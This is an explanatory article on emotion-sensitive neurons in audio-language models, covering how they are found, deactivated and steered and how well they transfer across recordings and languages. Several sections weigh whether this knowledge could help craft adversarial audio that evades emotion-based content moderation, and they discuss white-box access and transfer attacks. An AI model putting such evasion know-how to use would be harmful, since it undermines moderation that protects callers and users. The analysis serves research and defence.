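# Emotion neurons in speech models: attacks on speech emotion recognition, evasion of emotion-based moderation, and defences

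## Speech emotion recognition and the claim about emotion neurons

Speech emotion recognition (SER) assigns an emotion to a recording of someone talking, either as a label such as "angry" or "sad" or as a set of scores. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on SER. The most common motivation in these papers was to make voice systems respond better to their users. Others included mental health care and the screening of emergency and customer service calls.

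For most of the field's history, a speech emotion recogniser was a classifier trained only for this task. Large audio-language models (LALMs), which take speech as input and answer in text, can now also recognise emotion when asked. In 2026 researchers reported that small groups of units inside such models respond to particular emotions, and that silencing or amplifying those units shifts the model's emotion judgments. In August, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) warned in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* that people might use their findings to attack emotion recognisers or to evade content moderation that takes emotion into account. This warning combines several claims of very different strength.

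### Where the labels come from

Most recognisers classify speech using a short, fixed list of emotions. Anger is a category in 76% of the papers that Wong and colleagues surveyed, neutral in 73%, sadness in 67% and happiness in 66%. Fear is the next most common, at 31%. A smaller number of studies instead rate each utterance on continuous scales, usually valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to in control).

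The recordings are either acted or natural. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 collections in 15 languages for testing LALMs, and 28 of them are acted. In the acted collections, performers typically speak set sentences in one emotion after another, and the label usually records the emotion they meant to express. The other seven collections come from podcasts, talk shows, television and online media. Nobody asked those speakers what they meant to express, so listeners supply the labels, and listeners disagree. If one of five listeners hears a clip as neutral, two as angry and two as sad, there is no single right answer, but a researcher can keep the whole distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) as the label.

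Emotion is also much harder to recognise in natural speech than in acted speech. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio, an open LALM from Alibaba, further on these collections, its average macro-F1 was 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on natural speech. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections of each emotion.) Yet four of the six datasets that SER papers use most are acted, so a model with a good published result may still do poorly on real callers.

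A recognised emotion is a label that people, or a model trained on their labels, give to a sound, and it does not measure the speaker's mental state. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, caution that their results do not show that inferred emotion reliably indicates mental state, intent or truthfulness.

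### Unweighted average recall

The standard score in SER is unweighted average recall (UAR). *Towards interpretable emotion recognition* (2025) defines recall for an emotion as the fraction of that emotion's clips in the dataset that the model labels correctly. UAR is the mean of these recalls, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

In the August paper, Zhao and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o-4.5, an open LALM, 150 English podcast clips for each of five emotions. Their percentages work out as follows.

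| Emotion | Correct out of 150 | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 148 | 98.67 |
| Happiness | 31 | 20.67 |
| Anger | 21 | 14.00 |
| Sadness | 4 | 2.67 |
| Fear | 2 | 1.33 |

The five recalls average to a UAR of 27.47%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. In the full podcast corpus, neutral clips make up about two fifths of these five emotions and fearful ones about 1%. At those proportions, the same recalls would give an ordinary accuracy of roughly 48%. A reader who saw only that figure might think the model was tolerable and miss that it answers "neutral" to nearly everything.

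The example also matters for measuring attacks, because this model misses 86% of angry clips even when nobody is attacking it. A count of successful attacks on a recogniser has to cover only clips it labelled correctly beforehand, or the count will include errors it was already making.

### Voice against words

Speech conveys emotion through both its acoustics (pitch, loudness, pace and voice quality) and its words. The two can conflict, as in sarcasm, and which one a recogniser relies on matters a good deal to an attacker.

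Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, concluded that LALMs judge emotion mostly from the words. In one of their tests, actors spoke emotionally neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in varied emotional tones, and the models received only the audio. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for uniform guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, every model scored between 15% and 23%, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

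More recently, *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a speech synthesiser to copy the tone of an actor's recording onto new sentences, some of which conflicted with that tone. Each model had to name both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. When an angry voice spoke negative words, Qwen2-Audio got both answers right for 88% of the clips, but when the words were positive, it did so for only 2%. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from NVIDIA, fell from 88% to 44%. Qwen2-Audio's 88% is partly explained by its overuse of the answer "angry and negative", which was correct for only about a fifth of the clips that received it. The task is not easy for people either. Three human listeners, by majority vote, matched the intended vocal emotion on 64.6% of a sample.

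The claim that audio language models transcribe rather than listen is probably too strong as a generalisation. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech in which the sentences give no clue to the emotion. Asked directly, the model reached a macro-F1 of 66, which it could not have done from a transcript. (Alibaba has not disclosed the training data, so the model may have been trained on CREMA-D.) When the prompt asked it to write out the words first, the score dropped to 19.5. Acoustic information therefore does affect the answer, but how much depends on the wording of the prompt. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) reports that whenever a model works from audio, its errors are larger when voice and words conflict, in spontaneous and conversational speech as well as acted speech.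 An attacker would be targeting a judgment that is already unstable, and could shift it through the choice of words, without any signal processing.

### Inside an audio-language model

In an LALM, an audio encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, each covering a short stretch of time. A small module called the projector converts these vectors into the format in which the language model receives text tokens. The language model, a Transformer decoder, then processes the converted vectors together with the written instruction and produces its answer token by token.

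Qwen2.5-Omni, also from Alibaba, follows this plan and appears repeatedly in the work on emotion neurons. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) describes its encoder as derived from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and feeding a language model of 7 billion parameters without a separate transcription step. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) calls the part that produces text the Thinker. A second part, the Talker, generates speech from the Thinker's text and internal values, but emotion recognition does not need it.

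The neurons in question sit in the decoder. Each decoder layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. In these models the feed-forward block computes two lists of numbers of equal length from its input, *u* and *v*. It passes *u* through a smooth function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero:

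*g* = SiLU(*u*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

It then multiplies *g* and *v* entry by entry and converts the product back to the layer's normal width. Each entry of *g* acts as a gate that controls how much of the matching entry of *v* passes on. A "neuron" here means one of these gates, which takes a new value at every position in the sequence.

A gate is an *emotion-sensitive neuron* if it is positive more often for one emotion than for the others and altering it changes how the model recognises or produces that emotion. Researchers alter gates directly while the model runs. They either set a gate to zero (deactivation), which blocks its entry of *v*, or multiply it by a factor (steering). Multiplying by 1.5, for example, lets 50% more through.

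All this happens downstream of the encoder, so a disturbance in the sound that garbles the encoder's output also garbles the decoder's input, whether or not anyone knows which gates respond to anger. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper that working on the gates does not fully show how emotion cues spread through the rest of the model, for example through attention or the fusion of audio and text.

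### Adversarial examples and access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misjudges it. For audio, write *x* for the recording as a list of amplitude values and *f*(*x*) for the label the recogniser gives it. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, and keeps every entry within a small limit ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

The altered recording *x* + δ is an adversarial example if *f*(*x* + δ) is wrong while the correct label has stayed the same. Some researchers set the limit on δ as a signal-to-noise ratio instead. Some limit is necessary because anyone can change a recogniser's output by submitting a different recording. In SER, the condition about the correct label needs special care, because the correct label for natural speech is the emotion listeners hear. If an alteration makes an angry voice sound calm to people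 as well, a recogniser that labels it "calm" is correct.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong label, which is normally harder. With five emotions, for example, an angry clip has four wrong labels, and only one of them counts as success. Someone trying to get past a moderator probably wants something in between: any label except the one or two that would get the clip flagged.

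The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal values, and can calculate how each tiny change in the waveform would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit recordings and see the labels or scores the model returns. Attackers with only black-box access often build the adversarial example on another model that they do have, and hope that it transfers to the target. Finding emotion-sensitive neurons requires white-box access. Anyone can download the weights of the four LALMs in the August paper (MiniCPM-o-4.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio), but a company that screens calls or voice chat has no reason to publish the weights of its system.

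### The warning and its premises

In a single sentence in the paper's closing section on ethics, Zhao and colleagues warn that detailed knowledge of emotion-sensitive neurons "could facilitate targeted attacks on emotion recognition systems", or that people could exploit it to bypass affective content moderation, in which an inferred emotion counts towards the decision. They report no attacks on recognisers or moderation systems, and every intervention in the study took place inside a model in a research setting. They ask other researchers to develop safeguards, such as detectors for artificially manipulated emotional content. It is unclear whether they mean "targeted" in the technical sense, but that sense would fit, because a set of neurons tied to anger would be most useful to someone who wants to add or remove the label "angry" in particular.

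For the warning to be right about moderation, four things have to be true.

1. LALMs contain small sets of neurons that govern their emotion judgments.
2. Knowing which neurons these are helps someone make audio that changes those judgments.
3. The effect carries over to a deployed system that the attacker cannot inspect.
4. The moderation decision depends on emotion enough for a changed label to matter.

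The experiments on emotion neurons provide direct evidence about whether the neurons exist, but much less about whether attackers could use them. A researcher who sets a gate to zero changes the model directly while it runs. Someone who uploads a recording controls only the waveform, and would have to find a sound that changes the right gates in the right way after passing through the encoder, the projector and the earlier decoder layers. Even if this is possible, knowing about the neurons must make it easier than it already is for an attacker with full access to the model. These conditions are enough for an attack on a downloaded model that the attacker runs locally. To evade someone else's moderator, the attack must also work on a system the attacker has not seen, and the emotion label must affect that system's decisions.

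The unseen system may not be an LALM. Without extra training, both models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored below conventional supervised recognisers on all 30 datasets that allowed a comparison. With extra training, Qwen2-Audio beat those recognisers on ten. An operator who needs only an emotion label therefore still has good reason to run a plain classifier. A classifier made of a speech encoder and a small prediction layer has no text decoder, which is the part of an LALM that contains these neurons.

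## How emotion-sensitive neurons are found and tested

Much of the evidence for the first premise, that small sets of neurons govern an LALM's emotion judgments, comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, released in January 2026 and published in the ACL proceedings in July. They recorded which gates fire while Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 recognise emotions correctly, and selected those that favour one emotion. Then they switched those gates off or turned them up and checked which answers changed.

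### Recording firing rates

The clips came from three collections: IEMOCAP, which contains dialogues between pairs of actors; MELD, which contains scenes from the television series *Friends*; and MSP-Podcast, which contains natural speech from podcasts. Anger, happiness, neutral and sadness were used in all three, with frustration as the fifth emotion in IEMOCAP and surprise in the other two. The model received each clip with a numbered list of the five emotions and had to reply with a number. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the list for every clip.

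The researchers set aside a balanced test set (200 clips per emotion for IEMOCAP and MELD, 500 for MSP-Podcast). To search for emotion-sensitive neurons, they used only the remaining clips that the model had labelled correctly, so that its errors would not enter the statistics.

For each gate and each emotion *e*, they counted the positions in the sequence at which the gate was positive, *K*(*e*), and divided by the number of positions in all clips of that emotion, *T*(*e*), leaving out padding and special markers:

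*P*(*e*) = *K*(*e*) / *T*(*e*)

A gate that is positive at 420 of 1,000 positions in angry clips has a firing rate of 0.42 for anger. The rate does not measure how strongly the gate fires. A gate that stays positive throughout but doubles in value for angry speech would have the same rate for every emotion, so this search would miss it.

### Ranking the neurons

A selector is a rule that turns a neuron's firing rates into a score. Zhao and colleagues compared four selectors, all taken from earlier work on other kinds of neuron.

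*Activation probability* takes the firing rate as it stands, so the score for emotion *e* is *P*(*e*).

*Entropy* asks how evenly a neuron spreads its firing over the emotions. It first rescales the rates so that they add up to one, and then computes

*H* = −Σ *q*(*e*) ln *q*(*e*), where *q*(*e*) = *P*(*e*) / Σ *P*(*e*′)

A low *H* means that the neuron fires mostly for a few emotions. Since *H* is a single value for the whole neuron, not one per emotion, the researchers then used the firing rates to assign each neuron to an emotion.

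*Mean deviation* measures how far the rate for one emotion lies from the neuron's average rate *P̄* over all emotions, in either direction:

*D*(*e*) = |*P*(*e*) − *P̄*|

The *contrastive margin* is the gap between the highest rate and the second highest:

*M*(*e*) = *P*₁ − *P*₂ for the emotion with the highest rate, and 0 for every other emotion

A hypothetical neuron might fire at a rate of 0.42 for anger, 0.30 for happiness, 0.22 for neutral and 0.20 for sadness. Its margin for anger is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. Its average rate is 0.285, so its mean deviation for anger is 0.135. Rescaled to sum to 1, the rates are roughly 0.37, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.18, which give an entropy of about 1.34. Even firing across four emotions would give ln 4, or about 1.39, so by this measure the neuron appears barely selective for emotion.

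The selectors give different results for two more invented neurons. One fires almost all the time, with rates of 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93. The other rarely fires, with rates of 0.010, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.

| Invented neuron | Activation probability (anger) | Entropy | Mean deviation (anger) | Margin (anger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers anger | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| Always busy | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
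| Almost silent | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Activation probability ranks the neuron that fires often for every emotion highest, while entropy ranks the one that almost never fires highest, even though removing it would change very little. Only mean deviation and the margin give the top rank to the neuron that responds considerably more to anger than to other emotions.

For each selector and each emotion, Zhao and colleagues ranked all the gates in the decoder together and kept the top 0.5%, which is a few thousand gates per emotion in models of this size.

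### What deactivation and steering change

The researchers deactivated each set of neurons in turn. In separate runs, they steered each set by multiplying its gates by 1 + α, where α is a positive gain. They measured recognition on test clips of the same emotion as the set, for example angry clips for anger neurons, and on test clips of other emotions. The self-cross gap is the difference between the intervention's effects on these two groups of clips.

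The next table shows the margin selector's results, averaged over the three collections. The baseline is the unmodified model's accuracy, and the other columns are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Deactivation, same emotion | Deactivation, other emotions | Steering, same emotion | Steering, other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 46.2 | −13.50 | +1.75 | +2.73 | −0.60 |
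| Kimi-Audio | 56.6 | −11.65 | +0.44 | +1.94 | −0.39 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 53.6 | −14.63 | +0.70 | +3.35 | −0.72 |

(Kimi-Audio's −0.39 is probably a slip. The published self-cross gap for steering, 2.78, fits a value of −0.84, and one of the figures behind the average seems to have lost its minus sign.)

Deactivating the same number of random gates changed accuracy by at most about half a point. Mean deviation identified important neurons nearly as well as the margin did. Deactivating the neurons it selected lowered accuracy on the matching emotion by 13 to 15 points, but in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 this also lowered accuracy on the other emotions by 1 to 2 points. The reason may be that the mean deviation formula takes an absolute value, so a neuron can be selected for sadness because its activation is unusually low during sad speech. Zeroing such a neuron would mostly affect the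 other emotions.

Each set affects one emotion far more than the others, but "govern" overstates its role. Guessing among five emotions would score 20%. Qwen2.5-Omni scores about 26 points above that, and deactivation removes roughly half of the lead. In Kimi-Audio, it removes about a third. The rest of the recognition must come from gates outside the set or from parts of the model that the study did not alter.

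Steering has an even weaker effect, for two plausible reasons. It only scales existing gate values, so a gate near zero on a calm clip stays near zero after multiplication by 1.5. A moderate gain also adds only a fraction of a gate's contribution, while zeroing removes all of it.

The steering figures show how many more angry clips the model recognises as angry. An attacker who wants calm speech to register as anger would instead need the share of calm clips that change to "anger", which the study does not report. The small losses in accuracy on the other emotions suggest that few correct answers changed on balance, but answers that were already wrong could have moved to the steered emotion without affecting accuracy.

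*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in other models. Its speech experiments used 150 podcast clips for each of five emotions, with fear in place of surprise. Deactivation lowered recognition of the matching emotion by 11.73 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 5.34 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 14.94 in Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google. Recognition of the other emotions rose slightly in all three. Steering at α = 0.5 added 3.74 and 3.86 points in the first two models, but 10.53 in Gemma. The response to steering is therefore not always weak, and a defender should not rely on it being so. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman took part in all of this work, so replication by an outside group would still be valuable.

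### When the busiest neurons are the wrong ones

A selector that ignores the contrast between emotions can pick neurons that affect all of them. In Audio Flamingo 3, Zhao and colleagues deactivated the gates with the highest firing rates for an emotion. Accuracy on that emotion fell by 34.62 points, the largest such drop in the study and more than twice that from the margin selector, but accuracy on the other emotions fell by 35.30 points. The model's average accuracy dropped from 53.6% to about 19%, roughly chance.

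These gates most likely do general work that the model needs for any answer, like the busy neuron in the invented example, which fires for anger because it fires for everything. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the busiest gates lowered results for both the matching emotion and the others by a little over 7 points. In Kimi-Audio, surprisingly, removing them had little effect. Results rose by 0.27 points for the matching emotion and fell by 0.55 for the others.

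The entropy selector mostly failed because its neuron sets had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Omni or Kimi-Audio, as would be expected if many of their gates rarely fire. It found an emotion-specific effect only in Audio Flamingo 3, with a drop of 6.49 points against 1.88 for the others.

A claim to have found emotion neurons, whether from a researcher or an attacker, is best judged by how much more accuracy drops for the matching emotion than for the others when those neurons are disabled. The size of the drop alone is a poor guide, because disabling neurons that the whole model depends on also causes a large drop.

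### Set size, gain and depth

The figure of 0.5% is a compromise between damaging the matching emotion and sparing the others. When Zhao and colleagues varied it, even smaller sets concentrated their damage on the matching emotion, while larger sets damaged it more but also harmed the others. Similarly, a low steering gain mainly helps the chosen emotion, but a high one begins to disturb others. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the sets share circuitry later in the model.

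Finding the neurons takes few recordings. In the January study, the effects of deactivation levelled off quickly as the pool of correctly labelled clips grew. In August, Zhao and colleagues put the plateau at about 50 clips per emotion in each of the four models they tested. Their experiments used about 1,000 hours of computing on data-centre GPUs, including failed runs, but most of this went on the interventions, and recording the activations took much less. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to stop anyone who has the model's weights from finding the neurons.

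The neurons' depth in the model is less settled. All three models in the January study have 28 decoder layers, numbered from 0. The selected neurons clustered in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22, with few in layers 15 to 18. In the speech-and-faces paper, Zhao and colleagues describe them as rare in early layers and more frequent in middle and late ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the only model in both papers, they report a concentrated band in the middle. The papers include different parts of the input in their counts, which may explain some of this. Zhao and colleagues leave out the written instruction, whereas the January paper mentions leaving out only padding and special markers. The two papers also use slightly different sets of emotions. Where emotion neurons are found seems to depend on the vetting method as well as on the model.

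### Turning up neurons without choosing an emotion

Steering as described so far requires somebody to decide in advance which emotion to amplify. Zhao and colleagues also tried three methods that make no such choice, hoping to improve recognition in general. *2-Pass* runs the model once, takes its answer and amplifies the neurons for that emotion in a second run. *Union* amplifies the neurons for all five emotions together. *Mix* first averages the current gate values within each emotion's set, giving an evidence score *s*(*e*) in each layer, and then divides the gain among the emotions in proportion to

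*w*(*e*) = exp(*s*(*e*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*e*′)/τ)

where a smaller τ concentrates the gain on the emotion with the most evidence. A neuron in that emotion's set has its value multiplied by 1 + α*w*(*e*).

With α = 1, the highest gain they tried, average accuracy over the three collections changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Model | Random gates | 2-Pass | Mix | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
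| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.6 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

The improvements are so small that they may be noise. On IEMOCAP, at a lower gain, amplifying *random* gates raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy by 1.6 points, more than any improvement in the table. Kimi-Audio's losses are larger and seem less likely to be noise.

A weakness of 2-Pass is that it reinforces the first answer even when that answer is wrong. For Union, the researchers suggest that the emotions interfere with one another when all their neurons are amplified at once. They have not yet tested this directly, for instance by amplifying two emotions together and comparing the result with amplifying each alone. For now, the neurons look useful to someone who already knows which emotion to amplify, but of little use for improving a recogniser overall.

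### Are random neurons a fair comparison?

Much of the case for emotion neurons depends on comparing them with random sets of neurons of equal size, but work on text models suggests that matching size can be misleading. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen2.5 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They removed everything in a model's activations that lay along emotion directions, which are patterns spread over many units. In the smaller model, this lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by only 0.78 points.

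That result is weaker than it looks because removing the emotion directions disturbed the model more than removing random ones. Measured by the squared size of the change, the emotion removal altered 4.66% of the activations and the random removal 0.77%. When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion removal down until the disturbances were equal, the model still lost 2.39 points more than with the random removal. In the larger model, the extra loss was 1.10 points. On sentences from film reviews, it was below 0.7 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

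The January study has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues drew their random gates from the whole decoder, and a random gate may be inactive most of the time, in which case zeroing it does almost nothing. They mention that random sets matched layer by layer gave similar results in pilot checks, but this matching does not control for how active the gates are.

The comparison between emotions does not depend on the random sets, because it sets the same anger neurons to zero for both angry and sad clips. The disturbance is still not quite equal, because the selector chose gates that fire more often during angry clips. But if the amount of disturbance explained the whole effect, recognition of sad clips should also get worse, only by less. With the margin selector, recognition of the other emotions improves slightly, perhaps because the model mistakes fewer of those clips for anger. Steering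 also suggests an emotion-specific effect, since turning the neurons up improves recognition of the matching emotion, which damage alone would not do. The effect is probably real, but the near-zero results for random gates make it look more clear-cut than it is.

### Emotion or answer choice

It is also unclear what the neurons represent. In these experiments, the model labels a clip as angry by choosing an option from a list, so a gate that fires more often during angry clips might be responding to something in the speech, or it might be helping to select the answer.

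Shuffling the answer options deals with the simplest version of this problem. If anger is option 2 for one clip and option 5 for the next, a neuron that simply favours option 2 does not favour anger in particular. In their paper on speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues address a subtler version, accepting that neurons in late layers may partly encode a decision about the category. They argue that the neurons do more than handle words in the answer, because the options were shuffled, the model was told to output only the option's letter, and neurons found with pictures of faces also affect judgments of speech.

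These replies make it unlikely that the neurons encode an option's position or the word the model is about to output. But a neuron could still encode the model's decision that the answer is anger, whichever letter anger is assigned. This is hard to rule out because the search uses only clips the model labelled correctly, so every angry clip is also one the model called angry. Firing rates therefore cannot distinguish a response to the emotion in the clip from a response to the model's answer. The result with faces does not help much either, since a neuron that encodes the answer would be expected to work for both faces and voices.

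Researchers could test whether a gate tracks the speech or the model's answer by recording its activity on clips that the model gets wrong. If the gate fires when the model answers "neutral" to an angry clip, it is tracking something in the speech, whereas if it fires when the model answers "anger" to a neutral clip, it is tracking the answer. Researchers could also deactivate the early and late neurons separately, or remove the list of options and ask for a free description. Experiments in which a model *produces* emotional speech, with no options to choose from, are also relevant.

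Some of the anger neurons may respond to what speakers say rather than how they sound, because angry people tend to use angry words in natural recordings and LALMs rely heavily on the words. The January study did not separate these two effects.

The difference between neurons that respond to emotion in speech and neurons that only help choose an emotion label may not matter much to someone who only wants to change the label, because altering either kind changes it. The difference matters more for moderation, where an LALM might be asked whether a caller is abusive or a clip breaks a rule, and never asked to name an emotion. Neurons that respond to angry speech could well affect those answers too, whereas neurons that only help pick "anger" from a list might not.

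### Low accuracy and fixed labels

The experiments cover only gates in the decoder and treat emotions as separate categories. In the August paper, Zhao and colleagues leave scales such as valence and arousal for future work. A system that scores a voice from calm to agitated might depend on quite different neurons.

Low baseline accuracy is a more practical problem. MiniCPM-o-4.5 recognises fear so rarely that deactivating neurons can barely lower its accuracy, however important those neurons might be. Low accuracy also hampers the search for neurons, which requires correct answers from the model. For fear, MiniCPM-o-4.5 supplied only 36 usable clips across the eight languages in which the researchers looked for neurons, and none in Arabic or Polish. A weak result for fear in this model is therefore almost uninformative.

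High accuracy can also mislead, as with MiniCPM-o-4.5, which answers "neutral" by default even when its supposed neutral neurons are deactivated. Across all four models in the August paper, interventions affected anger, happiness and sadness most, and had weaker, less consistent effects on fear and neutral. Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to baseline accuracy, the neutral bias and the number of clips available. If they are right, the experiments cannot show whether fear has neurons as influential as those for anger.

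## Whether the same neurons work across recordings, languages and modalities

Researchers find emotion-sensitive neurons using a particular collection of recordings, and the neurons might work only for that collection. A gate that fires more for angry podcast guests than for sad ones could be responding to the microphone or the topic. In the January study, Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni by deactivating neurons found with one of their three collections while the model labelled clips from another. They did this for all six ordered pairs of collections.

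The effect partly carried over between collections. Deactivation still tended to hurt recognition of the matching emotion most, but how much depended on the pair of collections and sometimes on the direction of transfer. Neutral neurons transferred worst, and deactivating them either had little effect or affected other emotions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may label a clip neutral when it detects no other emotion, and that this boundary shifts between collections.

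Some unevenness was to be expected. Even when neurons were selected and tested on the same collection, deactivating them lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the matching emotion by 19.60 points on MELD, 13.50 on IEMOCAP and 7.40 on the podcasts. The list of emotions also matters, because the selector scores a neuron by how much more often it fires for its top emotion than for the next one. A neuron that fires often for both anger and frustration has a small margin in IEMOCAP, which includes both, but could have a large one in MELD, which includes surprise but not frustration. Language cannot explain the unevenness, since all three collections are in English.

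### Twelve languages

The August study covered four models and 12 languages, with one collection of recordings per language. Zhao and colleagues searched for neurons in eight of the languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing only. They used up to 50 correctly labelled clips per emotion in each language, because more clips had brought no further benefit.

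The neuron sets from different languages overlapped little. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The coefficient was mostly below 0.10, and the highest values were 0.15 to 0.16. At 0.10, two sets of equal size share about 18% of their neurons.

That is still far more than chance, since two random selections of 0.5% of the gates would share about 0.5% of their members. The fair baseline is somewhat higher, because many gates respond too little to emotion ever to be selected. Even within one language, a neuron just above the cut-off in one sample of clips can fall below it in another. The paper does not report how much the sets overlap when they come from different clips in the same language, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is due to language.

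Two sets with few neurons in common can have similar effects. In Kimi-Audio, deactivating the English set gave an average self-cross gap of −12.93 points over the 12 languages, and deactivating the Urdu set gave −13.66. Either the few shared neurons cause most of the effect, or the model contains several groups of neurons with similar functions.

Neurons identified from recordings in another language can have a larger effect than those identified from the same language. On Moroccan Arabic speech, Kimi-Audio's Arabic set produced a gap of −6.51, while its English set produced −16.00. If each language had its own emotion neurons, the Arabic set should have had the larger effect. A likelier explanation is that the Arabic collection is poorly suited to identifying emotion neurons.

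### Combining the languages

To find neurons that work in many languages, Zhao and colleagues combined the evidence from all eight. They first put each neuron's margin scores on a common scale within each language, then computed

*S*(*e*) = mean of the scores − λ × standard deviation of the scores

where both are taken over the languages. The penalty λ controls how much a neuron loses for being inconsistent. Three invented neurons show how it works.

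| Invented neuron | Scores in four languages | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Uneven | 9, 3, 3, 3 | 4.5 | 3.7 | −3.3 |
| Weak | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With no penalty, the uneven neuron ranks first, and with a light penalty the steady one does. A heavy penalty ranks even the weak neuron above the uneven one, although the uneven neuron scores higher in every language. The same problem appeared in the experiments, where the effects in all four models were strongest at small λ, fell sharply beyond about 1, and approached those of random gates by about 3.

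Zhao and colleagues chose λ = 0.3 and compared this fusion score with two simpler methods. *Overlap* ranks each neuron by its score in its weakest language. *Pooling* adds the firing counts from all languages and applies the selector once. The table shows the self-cross gap in percentage points, averaged over all 12 languages. A good set of neurons gives a large negative gap under deactivation and a large positive gap under steering.

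| Model and intervention | Best single language | Overlap | Pooling | Fusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, deactivation | −5.83 (English) | −9.72 | −9.33 | −9.92 |
| Kimi-Audio, deactivation | −13.66 (Urdu) | −7.18 | −16.98 | −17.60 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, deactivation | −7.64 (Mandarin) | −4.71 | −6.26 | −8.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, deactivation | −6.99 (English) | +0.58 | −6.05 | −7.07 |
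| Audio Flamingo 3, steering | +3.39 (English) | +1.98 | +4.27 | +4.45 |
| Kimi-Audio, steering | +5.44 (Urdu) | +3.32 | +6.93 | +6.95 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, steering | +5.26 (Mandarin) | +2.64 | +4.15 | +6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, steering | +3.78 (Mandarin) | −0.05 | +3.77 | +3.47 |

In Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, combining languages clearly helps, and plain pooling brings most of the gain. In the other two models, the fusion score's advantages under deactivation are 0.39 and 0.08 points, too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues also chose λ after a sweep averaged over all 12 languages, including the four reserved for testing, which could explain differences that small. Under steering, Qwen2.5-Omni is an exception, since its Mandarin neurons did slightly better than the fused set.

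In Audio Flamingo 3, deactivating the neurons that score reasonably well in every language has nearly the full effect. A common core therefore seems to cause much of the effect, which may help explain why deactivating different sets of neurons gives similar results. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deactivating neurons chosen the same way has no emotion-specific effect.

The fused neurons also worked in the four languages not used in the search. Audio Flamingo 3's gap under deactivation was −9.93 in these languages, compared with −9.92 in the other eight. Kimi-Audio's was −19.31, compared with −16.75, but it also had more accuracy to lose in these four collections, where its average UAR before deactivation was about 65%, against 52% in the others. The models may well have encountered all 12 languages in training, so these results are evidence about new recordings in languages outside the search, but only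 weak evidence about languages absent from training.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search, leaving out one of the eight languages at a time, and no single omission removed the gains. Even languages with little emotional speech data, such as Amharic, contributed something the others did not.

### How much of the pattern is shared

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the neurons' preference for particular emotions is common to all languages. They split each neuron's firing rate into a baseline, a general shift for each language, an emotion effect common to all languages, an emotion effect specific to each language, and noise.

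Suppose a neuron fires at a rate of 0.45 for angry English speech and 0.25 for sad English speech, but at 0.35 and 0.25 for angry and sad Urdu speech. It prefers anger by 0.20 in English and 0.10 in Urdu. The average preference, 0.15, belongs to the common effect, and the departures of 0.05 in either direction belong to the language-specific one. The *language-invariant share* compares the variances of the two effects:

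share = *V*(common) / (*V*(common) + *V*(specific))

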